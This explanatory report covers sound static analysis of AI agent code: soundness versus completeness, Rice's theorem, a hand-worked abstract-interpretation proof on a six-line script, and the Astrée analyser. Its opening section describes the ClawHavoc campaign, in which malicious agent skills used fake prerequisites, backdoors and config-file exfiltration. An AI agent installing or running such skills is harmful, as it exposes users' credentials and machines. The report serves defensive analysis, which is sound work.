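# Sound static analysis of agent code: what "no false positives" can and cannot guarantee

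## Agent code, alarms and the two meanings of "sound"

Static analysis works out what a program can do from its text, without running it. Compilers, bug finders and security scanners all use it. Some static analysers have a mathematical guarantee about their answers, usually based on abstract interpretation, a theory of safe approximation of program behaviour that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s. According to Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, such methods have become indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems and have spread slowly elsewhere. They have now reached the code that AI agents install and run. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, claims a soundness theorem for SkillFortify, an analyser of such code. The paper also reports a measured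 false positive rate of zero, but neither claim implies the other.

### What agents install and run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf, such as running a command or sending a message. Much of the code it runs comes from strangers. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a directory with one required file, SKILL.md, which holds metadata and instructions, and an optional folder of executable scripts. The format has a field for the tools a skill may use, but Willison (2025) noted that the specification marks the field as experimental, with a warning that support may vary between agents. A skill's declared capabilities are a fuller list of this kind, which names the resources the skill is said to need and the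 level of access to each.

Agents also call tool servers, programs that offer functions over a shared protocol such as the Model Context Protocol. Bhardwaj points out that a server under this protocol declares the types of its inputs and outputs but not what it may access on the machine, so a server that offers file search may also run shell commands. Agents also write code themselves, typically a short script for the task at hand, which quite possibly no person has read.

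The ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026 shows why anyone would want to check such code before it runs. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that users host on their own machines, and they can find third-party skills for it on the ClawHub marketplace (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi Security, a firm that sells protection against this kind of attack, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026).

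Those 335 skills posed as wallet trackers, video summarisers and the like. Their documentation listed a helper program to install under "Prerequisites". On Windows the helper came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot open. On macOS the user had to paste a command into the terminal, which decoded a hidden string and fetched a script from the attackers' server. That script downloaded and ran Atomic Stealer, a commercial program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The six remaining skills worked differently. Two contained what looked like working code for searching a prediction market, with a backdoor around line 180 that gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine as soon as the user ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool, read the agent's configuration file and sent the contents to an outside address. By 16 February,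 when the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, Koi had raised its count to 824.

Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, stresses that a skill acts with the agent's own access to files, shell and stored credentials. A malicious skill may therefore steal data the first time it runs. Running the skill in isolation and watching it would have revealed the backdoor only if a test happened to call the one search function that contained it. Static analysis is attractive here mainly because it examines branches that no test reaches. It still covers only part of ClawHavoc, because most of those attacks were in the skills' written instructions and only a few were in their code.

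### Four outcomes, two questions

A violation is a real execution in which a program breaks the property being checked. An alarm is the analyser's report that a violation may occur. A program either has a violation or doesn't, and the analyser either raises an alarm or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **The code has the fault** | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
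| **The code lacks the fault** | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

"Positive" in this table means that the checker raised an alarm. The convention matters, because a tool that certifies good programs could just as well call a certificate a positive result, and then the labels swap. Bertrand Meyer, in *Communications of the ACM*, finds the terms so treacherous that he asks program analysts to give them up. (His own article at one point glosses the symbol for true positives as the number of false positives.)

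What counts as "the fault" depends on whether the checker is looking for code that breaks a stated property P, such as "this skill never sends the agent's configuration file over the network", or for code that is malicious. Security tools tend to treat these as the same thing, but code can have either fault without the other. The fake weather tool has both. A backup skill that uploads the same file at its owner's request also breaks P, so an analyser that flags it for breaking P has raised a true alarm about harmless software. If P is instead "the skill uses only its declared capabilities", a skill that declares access to files and the network and then uses both to steal data satisfies P, even though it is malicious.

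Once P is precisely defined, whether a program violates it is a mathematical fact, regardless of what the program's author intended, but malice involves intent and consent, and in practice a person has to judge it. Koi reports that one of its researchers validated every finding in the ClawHub audit. Such a review can remove false positives in the second sense, but it cannot find malicious skills that the audit missed, so the audit's count of 341 is better read as a minimum than as a total.

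### One word, opposite promises

People who build program verifiers call an analyser sound when it misses no violation. Meyer gives the usual definitions, in which a sound analysis reports all errors and a complete one reports only errors. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* (2005), Xie, Naik and colleagues likewise define soundness as the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class.

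Part of the malware literature swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". In *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues call a detector sound if it never wrongly claims that a program is infected, and complete if it always detects an infected one. "Sound" is also used this way outside malware research. Advice on choosing analysis tools from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute calls a tool sound if it issues no false alarms, and a 2025 security course at POSTECH, a South Korean university, teaches that every bug a sound algorithm reports is real.

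Neither side has made a logical mistake. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, traces both usages to one definition from mathematical logic, on which an analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true. The difference lies in what the analysis claims. Write A for "the analyser raises an alarm on this program" and V for "this program has a violation". A verifier makes its claim when it raises no alarm, and the claim is that the program has no violation. Its soundness is therefore

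not A ⇒ not V, which is the same as V ⇒ A.

Every violation produces an alarm, so there are no misses. A bug finder makes its claim when it does raise an alarm, and the claim is that the bug is real. Its soundness is

A ⇒ V.

Every alarm corresponds to a violation, so there are no false alarms. Completeness is the converse for each meaning of "sound", which is why Smaragdakis can say that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder".

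The confusion over "sound" is at least twenty years old. In June 2005, a workshop on defect-detection tools opened with a discussion of soundness that paired the paper by Xie and colleagues with one by Patrice Godefroid of Bell Laboratories, who argued that verification research should look for "sound bugs". Reid (2020), in his notes on *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, explains that Godefroid meant bugs that can actually occur, and that "unsound bugs" were false alarms.

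From here on, this report uses "sound" only in the verifier's sense: a sound analyser reports every violation, so if it reports none, the code has none. A "complete" analyser loses no information that matters to the property, so it raises no false alarms. Dalla Preda and colleagues use "sound" differently, to describe a detector that raises no false alarms.

Someone deciding whether to install a skill needs to know which meaning of "sound" the vendor intends. Suppose a vendor writes "our analysis is sound" and the tool reports nothing about a weather skill. In the verifier's sense, the skill cannot break the property that was checked, and the user may rely on that. In the other sense, the user has learned nothing, since the vendor never promised to catch anything. If the tool flags the skill instead, the alarm may be false in the verifier's sense and somebody has to look into it, while in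 the other sense the fault is certainly there and the user can delete the skill at once. Cisco warns in the documentation for its own skill scanner, which Bhardwaj quotes, that "no findings does not mean no risk".

### Why no checker can promise both

No checker can avoid both misses and false alarms on every program if it checks a non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), Rice proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", which for programs means that no algorithm can correctly decide such a property in every case. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word "curl", which any editor can check. It does cover whether the script ever sends a file anywhere, because that depends on what happens when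 the script runs.

The reason is that a perfect checker for almost any behaviour could be turned into a solution of the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer in general. Coblenz, in lecture slides, makes the argument with division by zero, and it carries over to uploads. Suppose a checker always tells correctly whether a program uploads a file. Take any program q and any input i, and build a new program that does two things in order:

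1. It runs q on i inside a simulator that blocks uploads.
2. It uploads a file.

The new program uploads a file exactly when q halts on i, because otherwise it never reaches the second step. A perfect upload checker could therefore be used to decide whether q halts on i. No program can decide this for every q and i, so a perfect upload checker cannot exist. Likewise, no program can perfectly check for malice under any definition based on behaviour, as long as some programs meet the definition and others do not.

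An automatic checker that always answers must therefore sometimes miss real problems, sometimes raise false alarms, or both. Course slides from the University of Maryland list a third kind of failure, never finishing, which the condition "always answers" rules out. A checker may also answer "unknown", but in practice a marketplace must still admit or refuse the skill, so "unknown" has the effect of one verdict or the other.

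Either guarantee is easy to obtain alone, without even reading the code. A checker that flags every program is perfectly sound because it misses nothing, and one that flags no programs is perfectly complete because it raises no false alarms. If we take Koi's count of ClawHub in early February as correct, the first checker would catch all 341 malicious skills and wrongly flag the other 2,516. Its recall (the share of malicious items that it flags) would be 100%, but its precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious) would be about 12%. The second checker would have a false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) of zero, but its recall would also be zero.

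Useful tools lie between these two, and their designers disagree about which error to tolerate. Meyer thinks soundness is essential in principle because a missed error does more damage than a spurious warning, but he also says that "false alarms kill an analyzer" because people stop reading its output. Xie and colleagues deny that soundness is good or bad in itself. They weigh misses against computing time and the user's labour, and expect sound tools to be worthwhile mainly where a single miss could be catastrophic. Both errors matter in a skill marketplace. One missed malicious skill can empty a user's wallet, but a false positive rate of just 1% among the nearly 10,000 ClawHub skills that Koi had not called malicious by mid-February would mean almost a hundred wrongly accused packages, whose developers may complain.

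### Three routes to "no false positives"

A claim of "no false positives" can be consistent with Rice's theorem, depending on which programs it covers and what the analyser gives up. The most ambitious claim is that, for every program, each alarm the analyser raises corresponds to a real violation. Proving this requires showing that an alarm implies a violation (A ⇒ V). The usual soundness theorem shows that a violation implies an alarm (V ⇒ A), so the claim needs a separate proof. For a non-trivial property of program behaviour, an analyser that meets this guarantee and always gives an answer must miss some violations.

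A proof that a checker raises no false alarms can be limited to one program or one family of programs, because the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Meyer makes the same point about termination, which is undecidable in general, although analysers settle it correctly for very large classes of programs. If a sound analyser finishes on a program without raising any alarms, it has raised no false ones and has also proved that the program does not violate the property being checked. This result holds only for that program and that property, and a small edit to the program may lead to alarms.

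The last route is to run the checker on programs believed to be harmless and count the alarms. Bhardwaj's count of zero comes from 270 such skills. A count like this describes a sample, and it depends on who chose the programs and who decided that they were harmless. It should also be reported with recall, since a checker that flags nothing would score zero on the same 270 skills.

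## A six-line script analysed by hand: how the soundness theorem is proved

The usual soundness theorem states that every violation leads to an alarm. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, gave the general theory behind such theorems, and a very small program is enough to show how the proof goes. Suppose that a skill for counting the lines in a user's notes contains this script, the "notes script":

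```
1  mode = "report"
2  text = read("notes.txt")
3  if mode == "sync":
4      post(host, text)
5  while n < lines(text): n = n + 1
6  print(n)
```

The variable n starts at 0, and mode and text start as empty strings. The skill declares that it reads files and does not use the network. Line 4 would break that declaration if it ran, but it never runs, because line 1 sets mode to "report" and no later line changes it. The script has no violation, so any alarm about it is false.

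### Every state the script can reach

To prove that an analyser misses nothing, one needs an exact definition of what a program can do when it runs. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, recalls that he and Radhia Cousot found errors in other people's published analyses, including a wrong rule for the signs of numbers. They wanted to prove their own algorithms correct "rather than postulating that they work", and their key idea was to compare an analysis with a formal definition of program execution.

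For the notes script, a state has three parts:

- the number of the line that is about to run, or 7 once the script has finished
- the current values of mode, text and n
- a log of the accesses made so far, each with a resource (filesystem or network) and a level (READ or WRITE)

Line 2 adds "filesystem READ" to the log, line 4 would add "network WRITE", and the other lines add nothing. Programs don't normally keep such a log, but without it the state after an upload could be identical to a state where no upload had happened. In the lecture slides *Static Program Analysis*, Møller adds records to program executions for the same reason, to prove the soundness of an analysis that finds which assignments may have produced a variable's current value.

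If X is a set of states, let post(X) be the set of states that one step of execution can lead to from a state in X. Let Init contain only the starting state, which is at line 1 with an empty log. Now define

F(X) = Init ∪ post(X),

where ∪ is the union of two sets. Applying F to the empty set ∅ gives Init. A second application adds the state at line 2, and a third adds the states at line 3, one for each text that notes.txt might hold. The fourth adds states at line 5 and none at line 4, because mode is not "sync". If the file has k lines, the finished state turns up at application k + 6. Since k has no upper limit, no finite number of applications yields every reachable state, but the union of all the stages does. Call this union R.

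R is a fixpoint of F, meaning F(R) = R, because one more step from a reachable state only leads to another reachable state. It is also the least fixpoint. Any other fixpoint X contains the empty set, and if X contains one stage then it contains the next, since F(X) = X and F never gives a smaller result for a larger set. So X contains every stage and therefore all of R. This is usually written R = lfp F, and Møller calls R the program's reachable states collecting semantics.

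In R, no state is at line 4, and every log is either empty or holds the single entry "filesystem READ", so the script keeps to its declaration. A person can work out R by hand for a script this short, but Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding such questions about R, so an analyser has to compute something simpler.

### Nine summaries for infinitely many states

The simpler objects come from an abstract domain, an ordered set of summaries. Here each summary gives one level for the filesystem and one for the network. The levels are NONE, READ and WRITE, in ascending order, so there are nine possible summaries. For example, (READ, NONE) means "at most reads files, and doesn't touch the network".

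For two summaries a and b, a ⊑ b means that neither level in a is higher than the matching level in b. Their join, a ⊔ b, takes the higher level for each resource, so joining (READ, NONE) with (NONE, WRITE) gives (READ, WRITE).

Two maps connect the summaries to sets of states. The abstraction α(S) gives, for each resource, the highest level in any log in S, or NONE if no log mentions the resource. The concretisation γ(a) goes the other way and gives the set of all states whose logs stay within the levels in a. Together they form a Galois connection, because for every set of states S and every summary a,

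α(S) ⊑ a if and only if S ⊆ γ(a),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The proof is a chain of equivalent statements:

1. α(S) ⊑ a.
2. For each resource, the highest level in any log in S is at most the level in a.
3. For each resource, every entry in every log in S is at most the level in a.
4. Every state in S belongs to γ(a).
5. S ⊆ γ(a).

Statements 2 and 3 are equivalent because the largest of several items is within a limit exactly when all of them are. The other steps only apply the definitions. If S is empty, α(S) is (NONE, NONE) and both sides hold for every a. In *Abstract Interpretation*, a lecture at the École Normale Supérieure, Rival (2026) proves the same equivalence for several other domains, including one that appears below.

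Choosing a = α(S) makes the left side true, so S ⊆ γ(α(S)). This means a summary covers every state it came from, and usually many others. For example, the reachable states R have the summary (READ, NONE), but γ(READ, NONE) also contains states in which mode is "sync", although no run of the script produces one. This is an over-approximation, and it results from working with nine summaries instead of infinitely many states.

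### One rule for each line

The analysis keeps a table with a row for each line, summarising the states in which that line is about to run, and a seventh row for the finished script. The function α groups a set of states by line and summarises each group. For a given table, γ returns every state that fits the row for its line. The analysis applies ⊑ and ⊔ row by row. Since the Galois connection holds in each row, it holds for whole tables.

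Each line of the script has a transfer function, a rule that turns the summary before the line into the summary after it. Here, f is the filesystem level before the line and w is the network level.

| Line | Summary after the line | Passed on to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (f, w) | line 2 |
| 2 | (the higher of f and READ, w) | line 3 |
| 3 | (f, w) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 4 | (f, WRITE) | line 5 |
| 5 | (f, w) | lines 5 and 6 |
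| 6 | (f, w) | the end |

Line 3 passes its summary to both branches because the summary holds no value for `mode`. Line 5 passes its summary back to itself because it is a loop. The function F♯ (read "F sharp") applies all the rules at once. It puts (NONE, NONE) in row 1 and the join of all incoming summaries in every other row. Row 5 receives summaries from lines 3, 4 and 5.

The computation starts with (NONE, NONE) in every row and applies F♯ until nothing changes. Below, N, R and W stand for the three levels, and the filesystem level comes first in each pair.

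| Line | Start | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N, N | N, N | N, N | N, N | N, N |
| 2 | N, N | N, N | N, N | N, N | N, N |
| 3 | N, N | R, N | R, N | R, N | R, N |
| 4 | N, N | N, N | R, N | R, N | R, N |
| 5 | N, N | N, W | R, W | R, W | R, W |
| 6 | N, N | N, N | N, W | R, W | R, W |
| End | N, N | N, N | N, N | N, W | R, W |

A fifth application changes nothing, so the last column is the least fixpoint of F♯. The computation had to stop, however long notes.txt is, because the summary in each of the seven rows can rise at most four times from (NONE, NONE) to (WRITE, WRITE). At most 28 applications can therefore change anything.

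The analyser raises an alarm if any row exceeds the declared capabilities, which are (READ, NONE). The last three rows do, so it reports that the script may write to the network.

### From single steps to whole runs

F describes what the script really does, and F♯ is a calculation on tables. The theorem that connects them needs F and F♯ to be monotone, which means that a larger input never gives a smaller output. It also needs one condition that compares single steps:

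α(F(X)) ⊑ F♯(α(X)) for every set of states X.

The short form is α∘F ⊑ F♯∘α, where ∘ means "after". On the left, the script takes a real step and α summarises the result. On the right, α summarises first and the rules then work on the summary. The condition requires the rules to allow at least as much as really happens. The conclusion is about all runs at once:

α(lfp F) ⊑ lfp F♯.

**Proof.** Let a be the least fixpoint of F♯, so F♯(a) = a. Let X₀ be the empty set, and let Xₙ₊₁ = F(Xₙ) for each n ≥ 0. The main step is to show that α(Xₙ) ⊑ a for every n.

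1. The empty set is contained in γ(a), so α(X₀) ⊑ a by the Galois connection.
2. Suppose that α(Xₙ) ⊑ a. Then α(Xₙ₊₁) = α(F(Xₙ)) ⊑ F♯(α(Xₙ)) ⊑ F♯(a) = a. The first ⊑ is the condition on single steps. The second holds because F♯ is monotone.
3. So α(Xₙ) ⊑ a for every n, and the Galois connection turns this into Xₙ ⊆ γ(a).
4. The union of all the stages is lfp F, so lfp F ⊆ γ(a) as well. A last use of the Galois connection gives α(lfp F) ⊑ a, which is the claim.

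Rival states the theorem in this form for analysing loops and uses the same induction to prove a stronger version in which the condition is an equality.

We now check the condition for the notes script. The highest level in a union of two sets is the higher of their two highest levels, so α(X ∪ Y) = α(X) ⊔ α(Y), and we can check each line separately. Line 2 adds "filesystem READ" to every log, and its rule raises the filesystem level to at least READ. Line 3 sends each state to line 4 or line 5 with its log unchanged, and its rule covers both cases by sending the summary to both lines. Line 4 adds "network WRITE", and its rule sets the network level to WRITE. Lines 1, 5 and 6 don't change the log, and their rules don't change the summary.

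We can now prove the verifier's guarantee that if there is no alarm (¬A), there is no violation (¬V). Suppose the analyser raises no alarm on a script. Then every row of lfp F♯ lies within the declared capabilities. By the theorem, so does every row of α(R), and by the Galois connection, so does the log of every reachable state. If a run made an undeclared access, the state right after it would be in R with that access in its log, so no run makes one. The guarantee also covers runs that crash or never end, because R contains the state after every step.

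### What the proof takes for granted

The condition on single steps has to hold for every set of states, so the proof needs a correct rule for every construct in the language. Møller states the general result that the analysis is sound if each of its constituents is a sound abstraction of its counterpart in the real semantics. Rival builds such a proof for a small language, covering sequences of commands, then assignments, then loops. Cousot (1996) points out that soundness "can be established once for all", so a marketplace that receives a new skill only needs to run the analyser.

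But one bad rule breaks the guarantee. Suppose line 4 uploaded the file with a shell command, and the analyser skipped shell commands because it had no rule for them. For states at line 4, the left side of the condition would then include network WRITE and the right side would not. The theorem would no longer apply to scripts in which a shell command can run. The analyser would still print "no alarm" for some of these scripts, and a user couldn't tell that output from a proved result.

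The analyser can always safely assign (WRITE, WRITE) to a construct it has no better rule for, including a command that the script builds at run time, but it will then raise alarms on harmless scripts that use the construct.

The formal definition of execution can be wrong too. If notes.txt sits on a network drive, line 2 causes network traffic that the log doesn't record. The theorem is about the logs in the model, so someone has to judge whether they match what the machine does.

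### Domains in which the iteration never stops

With only nine summaries, every ascending chain is short, but many useful domains contain infinite ones. Suppose the analysis also tracked n as an interval between a lowest and a highest value. At line 5 the interval would start as [0, 0] and grow to [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. Because notes.txt has no length limit, the interval would never stop growing.

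The Cousots solved this with widening, an operation that replaces the join at loops. Cousot describes the original idea as pushing unstable bounds to infinity, so the interval for n would jump to [0, ∞) after a few rounds and stay there. The result of a widening must cover both of its inputs, which keeps the analysis sound, and any sequence built with it must stop changing after finitely many steps.

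With widening, the iteration may stop at a table a that is not the least fixpoint and satisfies only F♯(a) ⊑ a. The proof above still holds, because it used F♯(a) = a only at the end of step 2, where F♯(a) ⊑ a is sufficient. When the Cousots presented interval analysis at a conference, an audience member tried to find a program on which it would run for ever. Cousot remembers the session chair, Peter Naur, stopping him with "there is a proof, which means you cannot find a counter-example".

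Widening loses precision. Cousot gives the example of a loop that starts with i = 1 and adds 1 as long as i is less than some constant m. The intervals [1, 1], [1, 2] and [1, 3] widen to [1, M], where M is the largest integer the machine can hold. After the loop, i then seems to lie anywhere between m and M, although it always equals m, so a check that i equals m would raise a false alarm. Applying the rules once more, with the test i < m, brings the range inside the loop back to [1, m − 1] and gives i = m at the exit. In other programs, such improvements can continue forever or proceed very slowly, so the Cousots added an operation called narrowing to cut them short.

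### Why the alarm on the notes script is false

The analysis of the notes script used no widening, but it still raised a false alarm. The true summary of the states that reach line 5 is (READ, NONE), but the table has (READ, WRITE). This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the computed summary is at least as high as the true one.

The analysis of the notes script first loses precision at the test on line 3. Every real state there has mode equal to "report" and goes to line 5, but the summary doesn't record the value of mode, so the rule has to send the summary to line 4 as well. The join at line 5, where (READ, NONE) from the test meets (READ, WRITE) from the upload, then carries the network access into the rest of the table. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato observe in *Analyzing Program Analyses* that joins lose no information of their own under a Galois connection,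 because α(X ∪ Y) always equals α(X) ⊔ α(Y). They locate the losses in tests and assignments.

Better rules would not help, because all the rules in the table are already the best that nine summaries allow. For a given domain, the best sound rule for a step f is α∘f∘γ, which takes all the states that a summary covers, runs the real step on each and summarises the results. At line 3, γ(READ, NONE) includes states with mode equal to "sync", so the best rule also sends (READ, NONE) to line 4.

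The domain also cannot distinguish a line that no state reaches from one that states reach with empty logs, since it summarises both as (NONE, NONE). The rule for line 4 has to allow for the second case, so the first application of F♯ put a network WRITE at line 5 before anything had passed through the test. A tenth summary, "unreachable", would remove this ambiguity but not the alarm, because the test would still pass (READ, NONE) on to line 4 a few rounds later.

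The solution is to record mode as well. Constant propagation tracks whether a variable has one known value. Its domain has an element for "no value", one for each possible constant, and one for "any value". A set with a single value maps to that constant, and a set with several maps to "any value". Rival proves that this gives a Galois connection for integers, and the same argument works for strings.

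A combined summary now consists of the two access levels and the value of mode, or else it is "unreachable". Line 1 sets mode to "report". Line 3 passes its summary to line 4 only if mode is "sync" or "any value", and to line 5 unless mode is "sync". The other lines treat access levels as before and leave mode alone, and every line turns "unreachable" into "unreachable". The run starts with every row unreachable and settles after six applications:

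| Line | Filesystem, network | Value of mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NONE, NONE | "" |
| 2 | NONE, NONE | "report" |
| 3 | READ, NONE | "report" |
| 4 | unreachable | |
| 5 | READ, NONE | "report" |
| 6 | READ, NONE | "report" |
| End | READ, NONE | "report" |

Every row now lies within the declared capabilities, so the analyser no longer raises an alarm. The new rule for line 3 satisfies the condition on single steps, because a state with mode equal to "report" never goes to line 4. The theorem therefore applies, and the analyser has proved that this script never uses the network, whatever notes.txt contains.

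The alarm would return if line 1 chose between "report" and "summary" at random, because the two constants would join to "any value" and the analyser would again treat the test as able to succeed. That alarm would also be false, and a domain that keeps short lists of possible values would remove it. Developers of analysers can keep refining in this way until the alarms on one large program are gone. But if line 1 read mode from a settings file that might contain "sync", the alarm would be true, and no sound analysis could remove it.

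The skill's author could also delete lines 3 and 4, and the original nine summaries would then give an exact answer. *Making abstract models complete* (Giacobazzi and Mastroeni, 2016) studies the general form of this option, which is to change what the program does as little as possible without changing the domain.

### Completeness

An analysis is complete if the condition on single steps holds with equality:

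α∘F = F♯∘α.

Under completeness, summarising before the step gives the same result as summarising after it. The least fixpoints also agree, so α(lfp F) = lfp F♯. The soundness theorem already shows that the left side lies at or below the right. For the other direction, let R = lfp F. Then α(R) = α(F(R)) = F♯(α(R)), where the first equality holds because R is a fixpoint of F and the second holds by completeness. So α(R) is a fixpoint of F♯, and the least fixpoint of F♯ lies at or below it.

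Every alarm now corresponds to a real violation, which is A ⇒ V, the bug finder's guarantee. If some row of lfp F♯ exceeds the declared capabilities, then the same row of α(R) does too, because the two tables are equal. By the Galois connection, some reachable state has an undeclared access in its log, and the run that leads to it is a violation. The argument works because a declaration such as (READ, NONE) is one of the nine summaries. Completeness for those summaries would not show that alarms are true for a declaration outside them, such as one that lets a skill upload only to one particular host.

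Soundness requires only that α(F(X)) be at most F♯(α(X)), while completeness requires the two to be equal. The first analysis of the notes script is sound but not complete. For example, let X contain a single state at line 3 with mode equal to "report" and "filesystem READ" in its log. The real step leads only to line 5, so row 4 of α(F(X)) is (NONE, NONE), but row 4 of F♯(α(X)) is (READ, NONE).

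Even the refined analysis does not satisfy the equation for some sets of states. If X contains one state at line 3 with mode equal to "report" and another with "summary", neither goes to line 4, but the refined rules send "any value" there. The notes script never reaches both of these states, so the final table is still exact. The equation is therefore sufficient but not necessary for an exact result, and whether a run is exact can depend on which states the program reaches.

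Giacobazzi and colleagues show how delicate this is with two loops that differ in one digit. Both start with x = 9 and repeat as long as x is positive. If each round subtracts 1, interval analysis finds that x ends at 0, which is exactly right. If each round subtracts 2, x takes the values 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, ending at −1. The interval around these values is [−1, 9]. The loop stops only when x is not positive, so the analysis concludes that x ends somewhere in [−1, 0]. Because that range includes 0, a check that x never ends at 0 raises a false alarm.

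Amato and Scozzari note in *Observational Completeness on Abstract Interpretation* that combining the best abstraction of each step need not give the best abstraction of the whole program. Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that for any non-trivial domain, the set of programs on which the analysis is complete is not recursively enumerable. This means that no algorithm could list exactly those programs, even with unlimited time, so none can decide completeness for every program. They offer proof rules that can establish completeness for particular programs, and suggest using them to rank alarms. Alarms from an analysis proved complete would come first, because they are certain to be real.

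## Astrée: no false alarms on one family of flight-control programs

Adding one domain removed the false alarm on the notes script. The same kind of refinement has worked on programs of more than a hundred thousand lines. The best-known case is Astrée, the analyser to which Bhardwaj compares SkillFortify. Patrick and Radhia Cousot built it with colleagues at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. According to Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE*, the project began in 2001, when Airbus was planning a large new aircraft with much bigger control software and worried about the cost of testing that software.

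Astrée checks that C programs have no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array or computing a number too large for its variable (an overflow). The C standard and the details of the machine already define these errors, so Airbus engineers did not have to write a formal specification.

### From 1,200 alarms to none

In June 2003, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues explained in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* why they wanted almost no false alarms. They estimated that at a rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines, proving by hand that the alarms were false would take several person-years.

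Astrée's developers started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm on it was false. They picked some alarms and worked backwards through the code to find where the analyser had lost the necessary information. If the existing abstract domain could express the missing fact, they improved the rule or the widening that had dropped it. Otherwise they designed a new domain. One cause of imprecision often produced many alarms later in the program, so a single repair typically removed dozens, sometimes hundreds.

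Their main program had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. The team's previous analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on it. By the time of the 2003 paper, the count was down to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 the analyser proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software, also 132,000 lines, has no run-time errors. The proof took 1 hour 20 minutes and 300 MB of memory on an ordinary PC. The team then extended Astrée to the A380's software, and Airbus France began using it at the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft first flew.

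*The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) reported zero false alarms on three programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines. The shortest analysis took 46 minutes and the longest nearly 12 hours.

### Octagons for a rate limiter

Intervals are fast, but they describe each variable separately. Cousot and colleagues show where this fails with a rate limiter, a piece of code that makes an output Y follow an input X without changing by more than D in one round. X lies in [−128, 128], D lies in [0, 16] and Y starts at 0. Each round runs these lines with new values of X and D:

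```
S = Y
R = X - S
Y = X
if R <= -D:    Y = S - D
elif R >= D:   Y = S + D
```

Y always stays within [−128, 128] because it moves towards X and never overshoots it. In the first branch, for example, R ≤ −D means X ≤ S − D, so the new Y lies between X and the old Y.

Interval analysis cannot capture this argument. After one round, it computes the range [−128, 128] for Y. In the next round S has that range too, so S − D may be as low as −144 and S + D as high as 144. The round after that gives [−160, 160], and the range keeps growing by 16 at each end. No finite interval is stable, so the analyser reports a possible overflow, which is a false alarm.

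The octagon domain also records bounds on sums and differences of two variables, in the form ±x ± y ≤ c. It can record that R + S lies in [−128, 128], though not R = X − S itself, which relates three variables. In the first branch R is at most 0, so S is at least −128 and S − D is at least −144, however low Y was before. The second branch gives an upper limit of 144 in the same way. Any interval [−M, M] with M ≥ 144 is therefore stable. Astrée's widening takes limits from a fixed list and stops at [−261, 261], which is about twice the true range but small enough to rule out an overflow.

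Analysis time with octagons grows with the cube of the number of variables, so using a single octagon for 10,000 variables was infeasible. Blanchet and colleagues had the analyser pick small groups of variables that appear together in the code. On their main program, it picked 2,600 groups of about four variables each, but only 400 of these improved the result. Keeping only those 400 cut the analysis from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.

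### Ellipses for digital filters

A digital filter computes each new output from recent inputs and from its own earlier outputs. Control software is full of them, and Feret (2006), in *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, attributes almost all of the alarms then remaining on one family of programs to the lack of a domain for them. One of his examples computes

new output = 1.5x − 0.7y + t,

where x is the last output, y is the one before, and t combines the last three inputs. The inputs lie in [−1, 1], which puts t in [−1.6, 1.6].

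Suppose an interval analysis has found that x and y both lie in [−10, 10]. It must then allow for x = 10 and y = −10, which gives 15 + 7 = 22 before t is added. For any limit M, the next limit is larger, at 2.2M + 1.6, so again no finite interval is stable and the analyser warns of an overflow. Octagons fail as well, because each round rotates the set of possible pairs (x, y) and shrinks it only a little, so some corner of the octagon always ends up outside the old one.

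An ellipse has no corners. Let

q(x, y) = x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y².

If the input is zero, the next pair of outputs is (1.5x − 0.7y, x), and multiplying out gives

q(1.5x − 0.7y, x) = 0.7 q(x, y).

So each round multiplies √q by about 0.837, and the input t can add at most 1.6. If √q is at most k, it is at most 0.837k + 1.6 one round later, which is no more than k when k is at least 9.8. The pairs with √q ≤ 9.8 form an ellipse that the filter never leaves, and no output inside it exceeds 23 in absolute value. Feret's full version of the domain also tracks the exact effect of the latest inputs, which lowers this limit to 1.42. Both versions add a margin for the program's rounding errors.

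Feret ran Astrée on four programs in three configurations: without a filter domain, with the simple ellipses, and with the full domain. The smallest program had been in wide use for ten years, and the other three were versions of a program in development.

| Lines of C | Alarms, no filter domain | Alarms, simple ellipses | Alarms, full domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 292 | 3 | 0 |
| 216,000 | 203 | 0 | 0 |
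| 379,000 | 788 | 0 | 0 |
| 570,000 | 1,417 | 25 | 22 |

The last row shows that the results in the other three do not always generalise. The domains that had eliminated every alarm on three programs left 22 on a larger one from the same customer. Feret found that changing three lines of the larger program would remove those alarms without affecting what the program did.

### What silence on the A340 program proves

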